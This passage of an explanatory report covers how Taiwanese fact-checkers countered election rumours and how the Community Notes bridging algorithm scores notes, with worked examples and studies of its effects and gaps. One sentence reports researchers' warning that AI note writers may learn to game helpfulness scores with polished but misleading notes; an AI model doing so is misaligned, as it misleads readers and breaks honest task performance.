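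However, much of the public still seemed to believe the rumours, according to Radio Free Asia's *Media Watch*, though it gave no survey figures. On 16 January Ko wrote on Facebook that his party had videos of vote theft, but he softened his position the next day. The following week, legislators from his party argued for stricter counting rules using clips that fact-checkers had already debunked. The Center itself observed that the rumours stayed popular for a week and made voters of different camps more suspicious of one another.

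### The recall votes of 2025 and the local elections of 2026

In July and August 2025, voters rejected attempts to recall 31 KMT legislators. There seems to be no comparable timeline of the fact-checkers' work on those votes, but their difficulties with an earlier dispute, over the opposition's 6.6% cut to the 2025 budget, give some idea of what they faced. In *Navigating Numbers*, the Center's Li calls checking the budget claims "a daunting task", partly because the legislature did not publish its minutes in time. Fact-checkers could compare a rumour with the official count on the night of the presidential election, but in the budget dispute they had to wait for the record while both parties told their own versions.

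Most published figures on the local elections of 28 November 2026 describe the threat and the authorities' response. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that the National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million controversial messages from China in the first nine months of the year, about 48% more than in the previous year. Five days after the vote, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads* (林, 2026) reported that police had handled 316 cases of election disinformation and referred 188 of them, involving 249 people, for possible prosecution. Police also found 21 deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings).

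The number of suspicious accounts is a poor measure of harm. The government flagged nearly 2,700 accounts on Meta's Threads platform as part of a suspected Chinese campaign. Meta removed them but replied that none had posted about the election and most had no followers, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). More worryingly, the government found that about 260 accounts had spread over 2,150 AI-generated videos, which drew 2.35 million comments, shares and other interactions. These figures don't show how many viewers also saw a correction, or how soon.

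Police found most of the campaign's false election messages on Facebook and Threads, a new setting where posts are often public and Meta can delete them. A network that grew up around private chats can still explain why a video is false, but the government can ask Meta directly to remove it. The government's legal powers are narrow. Candidates can have a deepfake taken down after the police have examined it, but no law requires platforms to remove false text. The government proposed broader platform regulation in 2022 but withdrew it after objections about free speech. After the 2026 vote, the interior ministry said it would work on a removal procedure.

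### What made people trust the corrections

Independence from government is the reason Taiwanese activists give most readily. Eve Chiu, editor-in-chief of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Klepper and Wu that the center refuses government money to protect its independence. Billion Lee argues that heavy government involvement can look like an attack on free speech. Tang went further in an interview on SayIt (2020), saying that civic groups have more legitimacy in Taiwan than the state or business. A survey could test that claim by showing people the same correction attributed to a civic group, the government or a company. The October 2025 survey's findings on people's confidence in spotting fakes do not test it, because people can trust their own judgement and still distrust the fact-checkers.

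The 2024 corrections were also less independent than they looked. The fact-checkers relied on election officials to explain what had happened inside polling stations. The Central Election Commission's reply to the videos then matched the fact-checkers' reports almost word for word in places. Someone who distrusted the government could therefore see two apparently separate corrections as resting on the same official's word.

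The strongest outside support for the officials' account came from the losing side. For clips from Yilan and Taoyuan, the fact-checkers interviewed KMT election monitors who had watched the count in person and who backed the officials. Bridging algorithms also reward agreement between opposing sides, but most people who rate a note have not witnessed the events it describes.

The evidence is strongest for open records. In Taiwan, anyone may watch and film the count. Staff hold up each paper ballot and call it aloud, and the commission publishes the result for each station, so a sceptic could check the Pingtung figures without trusting the fact-checkers. But openness also supplied material for the rumours, because observers' own footage, cut short before staff corrected a mistake, looked like convincing evidence of fraud. The budget dispute shows how much harder the work becomes without a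 prompt public record. An AI developer's private logs are much closer to the missing minutes in that dispute than to the open count.

Local ties clearly helped with the checking. The Pingtung official investigated before any journalist called, and YouTubers such as Froggy Chiu, with more than 600,000 subscribers, explained the count to young people whom an official press conference might not have reached. It is harder to tell whether these ties also made people more willing to believe the result. Popular YouTubers and Instagram users had also spread the fraud claims, so familiarity could have made those claims more believable too.

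A shared outside threat may explain why so many groups joined in. Kenton Thibaut, an expert on Chinese disinformation at the Atlantic Council, told Klepper and Wu that Taiwan responds well partly because people take the threat seriously. The outside threat explains less about trust in the 2024 corrections, because much of the material alleging election fraud seemed to be domestic. People at the polling stations had filmed many of the clips, and the captions used colloquial Taiwanese phrasing. Distrust of elections also comes partly from Taiwan's own history, since many people regarded the KMT's elections as rigged during the decades of martial law before 1987.

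The parties also see the threat differently. The DPP is more hostile to Beijing than the KMT, and the AI videos the government reported in 2026 mostly attacked DPP politicians. Even an accurate warning about China can therefore look like an attempt to help the DPP. A January 2020 article, *Taiwan's War on Fake News Is Hitting the Wrong Targets*, already called the fight against Chinese disinformation "dangerously partisan".

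Critics can also point to Puma Shen, who co-founded Doublethink Lab, later became a DPP legislator and ran unsuccessfully for mayor of Taipei in 2026. His career gives KMT supporters an understandable reason to want someone else to confirm the group's research, though it doesn't make that research wrong. Corrections on YouTube face the same difficulty. *Understanding Voter Fraud Misinformation Videos on YouTube during Taiwan 2024 Election* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) found that DPP-aligned accounts made the most videos about the fraud claims, often to refute them. Those videos drew more comments but fewer likes than others. Cofacts avoids some of this trouble in group chats. When users invite its chatbot into a group, it volunteers corrections only for hoaxes that are not political.

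### Who pays

Organisations that refuse government money get much of their funding from technology companies. Google has given $1 million to Taiwanese fact-checking. Google's YouTube carried the compilation with 2.05 million views, so the fact-checkers took money from a company whose product had made their work harder. There is no sign that the money softened their reports, but it leaves them vulnerable if Google stops giving it. The Taiwan FactCheck Center has also checked posts for Meta, which has already begun to replace professional fact-checkers in other countries.

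Rights CoLab reports that Cofacts gets help with crowdfunding and administration from the Open Culture Foundation, a Taiwanese non-profit that supports open-source projects. Small donations protect Cofacts if any single company changes its plans, but they could not easily pay for two weeks of interviews with polling staff. If the professional services shrank, Cofacts would also lose many of the articles that let its volunteers answer quickly.

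### Why similar work ran into trouble in the United States

The Election Integrity Partnership did related work during the 2020 American presidential election. Stanford University and the University of Washington formed it with the analysis company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Its researchers tracked false claims about voting, published their findings and reported some posts to the platforms, which decided what to do with them. They also received reports from election officials and communicated with a federal cybersecurity agency.

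Critics saw this as government censorship through universities. In 2023 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford for records, and private plaintiffs sued the researchers. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a related case against federal officials lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had unlawfully pressured platforms. By then Stanford had sharply cut back the Internet Observatory, its research team in the partnership.

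Part of the difference is that Cofacts and the Taiwan FactCheck Center answer a claim and leave the original message where it is, so it is harder to accuse them of silencing anyone. The Taiwanese government makes its own requests to Meta to remove accounts, which keeps the fact-checkers further from any dispute over censorship. The other part is that the losing American president led the claims of fraud in 2020, whereas both of Taiwan's losing candidates conceded in 2024. If Ko had stood by his accusation of 16 January, the fact-checkers might have faced far more hostility.

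Andy Zhao, who led the Cofacts comparison, doubts that the model would work everywhere. In the Cornell summary, he says Cofacts succeeded by building on Taiwan's "user habits, the cultures, the background, and political and social structures". LINE's reach, g0v's programmers and the professionals' articles are examples. A group in Thailand copied Cofacts' free code to start a service called Cofact, but had to find its own volunteers and reliable sources.

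## How the bridging algorithm decides which notes are shown

Community Notes has spread more easily than Cofacts, partly because a large platform already has the users and mainly needs a way to turn their ratings into decisions. The bridging algorithm does this with a formula short enough to work through by hand.

### From a request to a displayed note

On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, any user can request a note through a post's menu, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. The post may then appear in a list for contributors, the users who have signed up to write and rate notes. Contributors who choose to write a note have 500 characters and must link to a source.

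Other contributors then rate the note before ordinary users can see it. On X they choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. New contributors on X must earn the right to write notes by building a record of ratings that match the algorithm's later verdicts, as Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026).

The algorithm scores each note and updates the score as ratings come in. A note with a high enough score is shown to everyone under the post. A very low score marks the note as unhelpful, and a score in between leaves it unresolved. New ratings can change a note's status. On Meta's platforms, a note may disappear and reappear during its first two weeks, after which its status is final.

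### What each term in the formula means

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the formula while most of them worked at Twitter. It predicts how a user u will rate a note n:

**predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n**

- μ (the Greek letter mu) is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, which is positive for someone who approves of notes more readily than most people do.
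- i_n is the helpfulness score, the part of the note's approval that leniency and viewpoint do not explain.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers the prediction. A note with a factor of 0 appeals equally to both sides.

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It starts with small random viewpoint factors and predicts every rating in the database. It then adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual ratings, and adjusts all the values slightly to reduce the total. After many rounds, people who approve of the same notes end up on the same side of zero, as do the notes they like, though which side is positive is arbitrary.

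The algorithm has to fit all the values together because a rater's position depends on which notes that person liked, and a note's position depends on who liked it. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted an extended version of the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes by 1.07 million people. The fitting took about three hours on a single graphics processor.

Shopping and film sites use the same kind of formula for recommendations. They use the product f_u × f_n to predict what a particular customer will like. Community Notes uses that product to account for one-sided appeal, then decides whether to show a note based on the approval that remains.

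In the 2022 version, X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40 and marks it as unhelpful if the score is −0.08 or below. The current rule also requires the note's viewpoint factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). X has added separate models for particular topics and groups of users, but they share the same basic design.

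### Two notes with six approvals out of eight

Suppose that μ is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of zero, and raters sit at either +1 or −1. This example leaves out the penalties for now. All six raters at +1 approve of note A, and both raters at −1 reject it. Note B has four raters on each side, and three of the four on each side approve.

For note A, the formula should predict 1 for the raters at +1 and 0 for those at −1:

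- 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1
- 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two lines gives 0.4 + 2 × i_n = 1, so the helpfulness score is 0.30. The viewpoint factor is then 0.5. For note B, the best single prediction for each side is that side's average rating, which is 0.75 for both. Both lines therefore equal 0.75, so the viewpoint factor is 0 and the helpfulness score is 0.55.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
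| Approval at +1 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Approval at −1 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Total approval | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Viewpoint factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

In this simple case, the helpfulness score is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus μ. Extra votes from one side make no difference. If 600 people at +1, rather than six, had approved of note A, it would still score 0.30. Real raters sit all along the line and differ in leniency, so the actual calculation is more complicated.

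### Why the algorithm penalises large values

Now suppose that eight raters at +1 approve of a third note, C, and nobody at −1 has rated it. The ratings show only that i_n + f_n should be about 0.8. Note C might be helpful to everyone or appeal only to one side, and the ratings fit both explanations equally well.

The algorithm chooses between these explanations by adding a penalty for large values to the total error. It multiplies the square of each viewpoint factor by 0.03, but the squares of μ, the leniency values and the helpfulness scores by 0.15. A high helpfulness score therefore adds a larger penalty than a viewpoint factor of the same size, so the algorithm attributes most of the approval to viewpoint. With these penalties and the same rater positions as before, note C gets a helpfulness score of about 0.13 and stays hidden. If the two penalties were equal, it would score about 0.40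 and might appear without any approval from the other side. Notes A and B hardly change, at 0.29 and 0.54, because both sides have rated them.

Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they thought it worse to show a poor note than to hide a good one. The penalties also keep the values of notes and raters with few ratings close to zero, so two or three ratings cannot produce an extreme score.

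### Why some ratings do not count

The 2022 version of the algorithm runs the whole calculation twice. The first run gives each note a provisional verdict. Before the second run, the algorithm drops raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of those verdicts, along with people whose own notes had done badly. These filters are meant to keep careless or malicious people from affecting the result, and they removed roughly half of the raters and ratings.

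The algorithm judges raters by whether they agree with a verdict they helped to produce, so someone who correctly rejects a popular but false note loses standing. In September 2022, X increased the pressure to agree by making permission to write notes depend on the same kind of agreement. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after this change. The share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and among 1,202 people active in both periods, viewpoint became less predictive of their ratings.

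Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that people in the minority began to vote strategically. That is plausible, but the same figures could mean that some raters became less partisan, which X would welcome. The new rule was also not the only change in those months, since Elon Musk bought Twitter that October.

### Agreement is not the same as truth

The formula has no term for evidence, so facts affect the score only when raters check them and vote accordingly. Note B would still score 0.55 if it gave a wrong date and its raters overlooked the mistake, and note A would still score 0.30 if it was entirely accurate but the two raters at −1 disliked its conclusion.

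Agreement can still reasonably be treated as some evidence of accuracy, because people on opposite sides tend to make different partisan mistakes, and a claim that both accept has probably withstood scrutiny from each. But this doesn't protect against mistakes that both sides share, such as when a forged document fools everyone. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) give the example of a prejudice against a minority that some people on the left and right share. They also point out that approval across a divide requires only a positive reaction, and people can react positively to something without agreeing that it is true.

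The question raters are asked also matters. Wojcik and colleagues cite experiments in which small, politically balanced groups rated accuracy and predicted professional fact-checkers' verdicts well. Community Notes instead asks whether a note is helpful, and raters may say yes because it is clear, polite or well sourced. Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom are on X's team, warn in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that polished but misleading notes could pass if helpfulness ratings don't track accuracy, a danger that grows when AI note writers learn to aim for high scores.

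Twitter's original tests do not establish whether the notes shown are accurate. Wojcik and colleagues called a note "informative" if people who saw it were less likely to agree with the post's main claim. A persuasive false note about a true post would also pass that test, so someone has to check the notes against the evidence.

### The algorithm recognises only one line of disagreement

The viewpoint factor is a single number, so the algorithm can place people on only one line. Wojcik and colleagues chose one number for a small early dataset, in which a second hardly improved the predictions. They expected to add more numbers as more people contributed. In mid-2026, every model in X's system still used only one.

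Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough. They hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. Adding a second line reduced the error by about a quarter as much as the first had, and a third barely reduced it further. The first line looks like political left against right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes on Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine lie furthest along it.

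Andreou and Sirivianos also fitted the model without any notes on Covid-19 or Ukraine. A rater's second number, learned from other topics, still helped to predict how that person would rate notes on those two subjects. This is good evidence that the second number reflects something lasting about the raters. The label is less certain because the study did not directly measure anyone's trust in institutions, and some of the pattern may come from differences between countries or languages.

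The missing second line seems to matter for notes that do not divide left from right. Among such notes with at least 100 ratings, X showed 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second line but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. However, the notes that caused the most disagreement had low helpfulness scores whether the model used one line or two, so adding a line would not by itself get them shown, and some may just be worse notes. The current model cannot distinguish a note that scores low because everybody finds it mediocre from one that scores low because people who trust institutions like it and others reject it.

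X would still have to decide how to use that information. If it required agreement across both lines, even fewer notes would appear. If it accepted agreement across either line, more would appear, including some that only one political side likes.

A minority of contributors also does most to define what counts as disagreement. In the same data, the most active 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of the ratings. That is still far less concentrated than Cofacts, where nine accounts wrote four fifths of the answers.

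### Majority votes, expert verdicts and Polis

A simple majority vote would have shown both note A and note B, since 75% of raters approved of each. Twitter's first rule, which required 84% approval, would have hidden both. Neither rule accounts for who voted, so the larger or better organised side can often decide whether a note is shown.

Wojcik and colleagues compared their bridging algorithm with the 84% rule in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, and people who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely. Democrats rated the algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful than notes from the simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful.

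The real advantage may be smaller. The survey covered only 38 notes, and the researchers used it to choose between several algorithms, so the one they chose may have done well partly by chance. A larger survey in April 2022, with new notes, found a reduction of 26%, although it included notes that scored too low for Twitter to display. It did not test the 84% rule again.

An expert verdict depends on evidence instead of approval, so it can be right even when both sides are wrong. The Taiwan FactCheck Center could publish its explanation of the Pingtung ballot box once it had traced the clip and interviewed the official. A note with the same explanation would have needed approval from people in rival camps, some of whom wanted to believe that the election was stolen. But relying on experts requires readers to trust them, and Wojcik and colleagues cite an American survey in which about 70%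 of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. Bridging is meant to earn that trust by showing readers only notes that people on their own side have also approved.

Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan has used for public consultations on digital policy, is closer to Community Notes. The organisers of a consultation pose a question, such as how a country should protect its wildlife. Participants see short statements one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements for others to vote on.

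The software records the votes in a table, with a row for each person, a column for each statement, and +1, −1 or 0 in each cell. It compresses this table into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together. It then divides them into two to five groups, choosing the number that best fits the votes, and reports how much support each statement has in each group. Statements with strong support in every group are possible common ground.

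Polis draws a new map for each conversation, so the groups reflect the subject under discussion, whereas X applies a line learned from past ratings to notes on every subject. X also has to decide whether to show each note, while Polis gives officials a picture of public opinion and leaves the decision to them. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, estimate that a thorough analysis of one Polis conversation typically takes dozens of hours. Polis suits questions about what people want, but it should not be used to settle factual questions, such as whether a ballot box had a false floor.

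### From Birdwatch to other platforms

The idea of rewarding people for winning support from opponents is older than Community Notes. YourView, an Australian site that operated before the 2013 federal election, gave participants a credibility score that rose mainly when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments.

Twitter's *Introducing Birdwatch, a community-based approach to misinformation* announced in 2021 that notes would at first appear only on a separate site. Twitter had interviewed more than 100 people from across the political spectrum, who liked having notes in the community's voice instead of Twitter's. Before the bridging formula, Birdwatch used the simpler 84% rule to choose which notes to show. Researchers soon pointed out that coordinated groups could abuse this rule, and Twitter's team developed the bridging formula over the following year.

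Around the same time, a white paper introduced the term "bridging-based ranking" and gave Birdwatch as an example. In January 2023, Ovadya and Thorburn broadened the idea, defining bridging as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides" and applying it to social media feeds, tools such as Polis, and facilitated face-to-face meetings. They consider approval from people who usually disagree only one possible, imperfect sign of success, since a feed that rewarded it might fill up with puppy videos. Community Notes partly avoids this problem because each note must respond to a particular post.

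YouTube, Meta and TikTok later introduced their own versions. According to Truong and colleagues, Meta and TikTok adopted the same core algorithm as X. By July 2025, TikTok reported more than 80,000 contributors and Meta about 70,000. Meta's version differs in some details. Raters can choose only "helpful" or "not helpful" and cannot change a rating afterwards, and their votes start to count only after they have rated ten notes.

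### What open code and data let outsiders check

X publishes the algorithm's code, the notes, the ratings and each note's status history, with IDs in place of contributors' names. It does not publish the notes' viewpoint factors, but outsiders can recalculate them by running the code on the ratings, as Alimohammadi and colleagues did for each week of their study.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether X follows its own rule by calculating helpfulness scores from the public ratings and comparing them with X's decisions. A randomly chosen shown note has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected note 99.3% of the time. This is strong evidence that X does not secretly override its rule on a large scale. The test would not detect interference with a handful of notes, and the ratings themselves could still come from fake accounts.

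Outsiders can also test the algorithm under conditions that have not occurred on X. Truong and colleagues ran the real code on invented ratings. Because they knew which notes deserved to appear, they could count the algorithm's mistakes. An attacker could use the code in the same way to plan a campaign. X delays the release of ratings (by 48 hours in the 2022 version), which makes it harder for people to copy earlier votes.

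Other people use the data to follow individual notes. The Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* describes a site where anyone can search shown and hidden notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* reports that Tow Center journalists examined a note that stopped being shown after the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote it down.

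Researchers who had measured the delays told the Oversight Board (2025) in a public comment that their analysis was possible only because of X's openness. They credited public criticism of the delays with prompting X to try a new scoring method in November 2025.

But X can also withdraw some of this openness at will, because it keeps only the latest version of the data online. Andreou and Sirivianos had 212.9 million usable ratings in the release of 14 June 2026 but only 55.7 million in the release of 5 July. Nobody can now download the June file to repeat their full analysis.

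Truong and colleagues report that neither Meta nor TikTok gives outsiders access to its data or algorithm. This makes it hard to confirm that their systems work like X's. Meta describes its rule in words. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a request for a policy advisory opinion, adds that the number of raters a note needs depends on who they are and on how many people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In September 2026 Meta was still working out how best to share more. Until it does, a contributor whose note stays hidden on Facebook cannot rerun the calculation to learn whether the note divided its raters or had too few of them.

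## What Community Notes achieves and where it fails

Because X publishes its notes and ratings, outsiders can measure what happens to a post after a note appears under it. But comparing noted posts with all other posts could mislead. A post gets a note only if people see it, write a correction and rate that correction, and raters who usually disagree accept it. Noted posts are therefore likely to be more popular and more plainly wrong than the rest, and either difference could change how fast they stop spreading. To account for this, the studies of sharing compare noted posts with similar posts that had no note, and the main study of trust uses an experiment.

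### Sharing falls by about half after a note appears

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. For three weeks they recorded each post's reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. X showed a note on 6,757 of the posts. For each of these, they built a comparison from posts whose notes never appeared, weighted so that their average closely matched the noted post's figures over the hours before its note. The estimated effect of the note is the difference between the two afterwards.

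In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes than their controls. Replies were 21.9% lower and views only 13.5% lower. Most people who would have seen the post still saw it, but they were much less likely to pass it on. Slaughter and colleagues point out that some users may still have believed the post but become reluctant to support it in public.

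The method controls well for popularity, because each stand-in had been spreading at the same pace as the noted post. When the researchers pretended that every note had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect during that hour, as expected if the method is sound. The results also held when they used only posts whose hidden notes had scored fairly high. Separating a note's effect from that of other news arriving at the same time is harder. If a newspaper debunks a claim, its article may both persuade raters to approve the note and stop people from sharing the post, and the method would attribute the whole drop in sharing to the note.

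Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a different method and covered a longer period, from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched posts that displayed a note with posts that did not but were similar in author, topic and tone, which gave 40,900 posts for the main comparison. They then measured how much reposting slowed in each group between the four hours before the note and the twelve hours after it. Because they compared only these changes, any constant difference in popularity between the groups cancels out.

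By this measure, a note reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average. The effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. The comparison assumes that reposting would have slowed at the same rate in both groups without notes. This assumption seems reasonable because the two groups had followed almost parallel trends beforehand, and the result held when the researchers allowed the later trends to diverge by twice the largest earlier gap.

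The two estimates are closer than they look. An earlier analysis by Chuai's team found reductions of 45.6% to 55.2% for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, and notes seem to have become more effective since. However, Slaughter and colleagues found larger effects on posts with images or video than on text-only posts, while Chuai's team found smaller effects on posts with media. Chuai's team also found that notes did less to slow political posts and posts from accounts with many followers, which often matter most.

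Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts, which is the only way a note gets the original claim removed. Chuai and colleagues found that a shown note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. If 5 in 100 authors would have deleted a post anyway, about 9 in 100 would delete it with a note. Researchers at the University of Rochester attribute these deletions mainly to authors' concern for their reputation. The Rochester researchers also found that, among authors who deleted a post, those who received a note sooner deleted it sooner.

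### Most of the sharing comes before the note

The 46% figure covers only reposts made after the note appears. Over a post's whole life, Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes reduced reposts by 11.6% and views by 5.5%. The average noted post had 1,975 reposts and would have had 2,234 without a note. That difference of 259 is 46% of the roughly 560 reposts that would have come after the note, so about three quarters of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

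Chuai and colleagues reach a similar figure of 14.9% for the first 36 hours after posting. The average noted post collected half of its reposts from that period within 6.25 hours, while half of the notes took more than 18 hours to appear. They estimate that the notes would have prevented 52.3% of the reposts if every note had appeared two hours after the post. Notes that appeared after 24 hours made no measurable difference to the total.

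Slaughter and colleagues divided their noted posts into four equal groups by delay:

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get quick notes may differ from the rest in other ways too, so the table does not prove that delay alone causes the decline. The slowest notes may even have drawn attention to forgotten posts. After those notes appeared, views grew 13.6% more than they would have without a note, and replies grew 27% more.

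### Why the published delays disagree

Estimates of the delay range from about six hours to more than two and a half days, largely because they measure different things. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the average time from post to note was 62.9 hours, but the median was 18.1 because some very late notes raise the average. ISD found a median of more than 15 hours. Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours for January 2021 to January 2025, which is so far below 62.9 that it probably counts from the note's submission rather than from the post.

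R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports a median delay of about six hours for September 2025 to March 2026. The earlier average of 26 hours is about four times as long, but much of that difference may come from comparing an average with a median. In Chuai and colleagues' study, the average was about three and a half times the median. If that ratio also holds for the 26-hour average, the corresponding median would be seven or eight hours, and notes have become only slightly faster.

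If the six hours instead run from the publication of the post, they should be compared with the earlier medians of 15 to 23 hours, and the improvement is large. Some improvement is likely either way, because X has shortened the time it needs to run the algorithm and display a note, now attaches existing notes automatically to other posts with the same image or link, and has admitted AI note writers. Even so, the average noted post in Chuai and colleagues' study collected half of its early reposts in about six hours.

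### Readers trust the explanation more than the crowd

An experiment avoids the problem of unusual posts by randomly assigning which correction each person sees. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, recruited 1,810 Americans, balanced by party, and showed them 36 posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw no corrections. Others saw a short label on each misleading post that attributed the verdict to either expert fact-checkers or the community. The rest saw real notes from X that explained what was wrong.

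On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their trust in the expert label at 0.59 on average, the community label at 0.57 and the notes at 0.63. After adjusting for differences between people and posts, replacing an expert label with a note raised trust by 4.8 percentage points. Trust rose among supporters of both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, with the smallest gain, 2.3 points, among Trump supporters when the post favoured their own side. Notes also helped people recognise misleading posts more than either label did.

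This is good evidence that people trust an explanation more than a bare label. It doesn't support the popular idea that people trust a correction more because other users wrote it, since the community label did slightly worse than the expert one. The experiment also had no group that saw explanations written by experts, so it couldn't compare them with explanations written by users. *Trust the crowd*, a later study of claims about homelessness, comes closer to that comparison. It found that crowdsourced fact-checks reduced confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones.

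The experiment also did not test whether agreement between opposing sides makes notes more trusted, because every note in it had already passed the bridging algorithm. Twitter's December 2021 survey is better evidence on that question. In it, Republicans in particular found notes chosen by bridging more helpful than notes chosen by simpler rules. The survey was small, and the company ran it on its own product. Bridging probably raises trust, but it is uncertain by how much.

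### Accurate notes that stay hidden

The notes that X shows are generally accurate, according to earlier studies that Truong and colleagues cite. This fits the algorithm's design, since Twitter's team chose to accept hiding some good notes rather than risk showing poor ones. But the accuracy of the notes shown doesn't mean that contributors as a whole are reliable.

A false note can also do harm before the algorithm rejects it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note which wrongly said that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X showed the note only to contributors, but screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that he later deleted. By then, other people were publicly accusing MSNBC of manipulation.

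Most notes never reach a verdict. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 1.85 million notes on X up to January 2025, of which 7.9% were shown, 4.0% had been rated unhelpful and 88.1% were unresolved. The last figure overstates the failure, because one post can attract many notes but needs only one, and some notes deserve to stay hidden. The result is somewhat better when counted by post, as Truong and colleagues report that 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ended up with a shown one.

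X showed 13.1% of notes in March 2024, its highest share, but only 8.2% by May 2025. Over roughly the same period, contributors became quicker to leave. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Truong and colleagues link the two declines, because people whose notes never appear are less likely to continue.

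To measure how many misleading posts go uncorrected, researchers need a separate list of misleading posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group critical of X, collected 283 misleading posts about that year's American election for which contributors had written accurate notes. X did not display those notes on 209 of the posts, according to Fortune (2024). ISD found that Community Notes covered only 10% of the high-engagement false posts it examined about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published in Indicator, which covers online deception, used posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025.

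The most recent sample comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites. In October 2026 it announced that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the midterm elections. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) shows that the figure is a share of posts rather than claims. AFP's dispatch, in The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), mentions only "dozens" of posts, 13 of which had notes. If those 13 are the remaining 6.9%, NewsGuard reviewed about 188 posts.

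| Sample | Share with a shown note |
|---|---|
| 2024 election posts on X that already had an accurate proposed note (Center for Countering Digital Hate) | 26% |
| Hurricane posts on X, 2024 (ISD) | 10% |
| Posts on X debunked by AFP since April 2025 (Mantzarlis) | 20.5% |
| Posts on Instagram debunked by AFP since April 2025 (Mantzarlis) | 3.0% |
| 2026 midterm posts on X (NewsGuard, as reported by The Straits Times) | 6.9% |

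The 188 posts NewsGuard reviewed repeated only 27 different claims, so the sample is less varied than 188 separate falsehoods would be. It also covers the kind of topic on which notes do worst. Posts repeating 23 of the claims had no notes, so the 13 notes presumably concerned the other four. Musk had promoted at least four of the 23 uncorrected claims. Recent posts may have received a note after NewsGuard checked them. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) pointed out that AFP's report gave neither the dates of the review nor the method of calculation.

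The five samples differ too much to show whether coverage is improving or getting worse. Every post in the Center's sample already had an accurate note written for it, which should raise its figure above the others. Nobody knows the coverage for X as a whole, because measuring it would require access to every post and a reliable way to identify the misleading ones. The samples were chosen for different purposes, yet all five indicate that most false posts on X about subjects professional checkers consider important never get a visible note.

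If users come to expect a note on every false post, they may also take a missing note as a sign that a post is true. Slaughter and colleagues could not test for this effect, which would matter more when fewer false posts get notes.

### When one side can veto a correction

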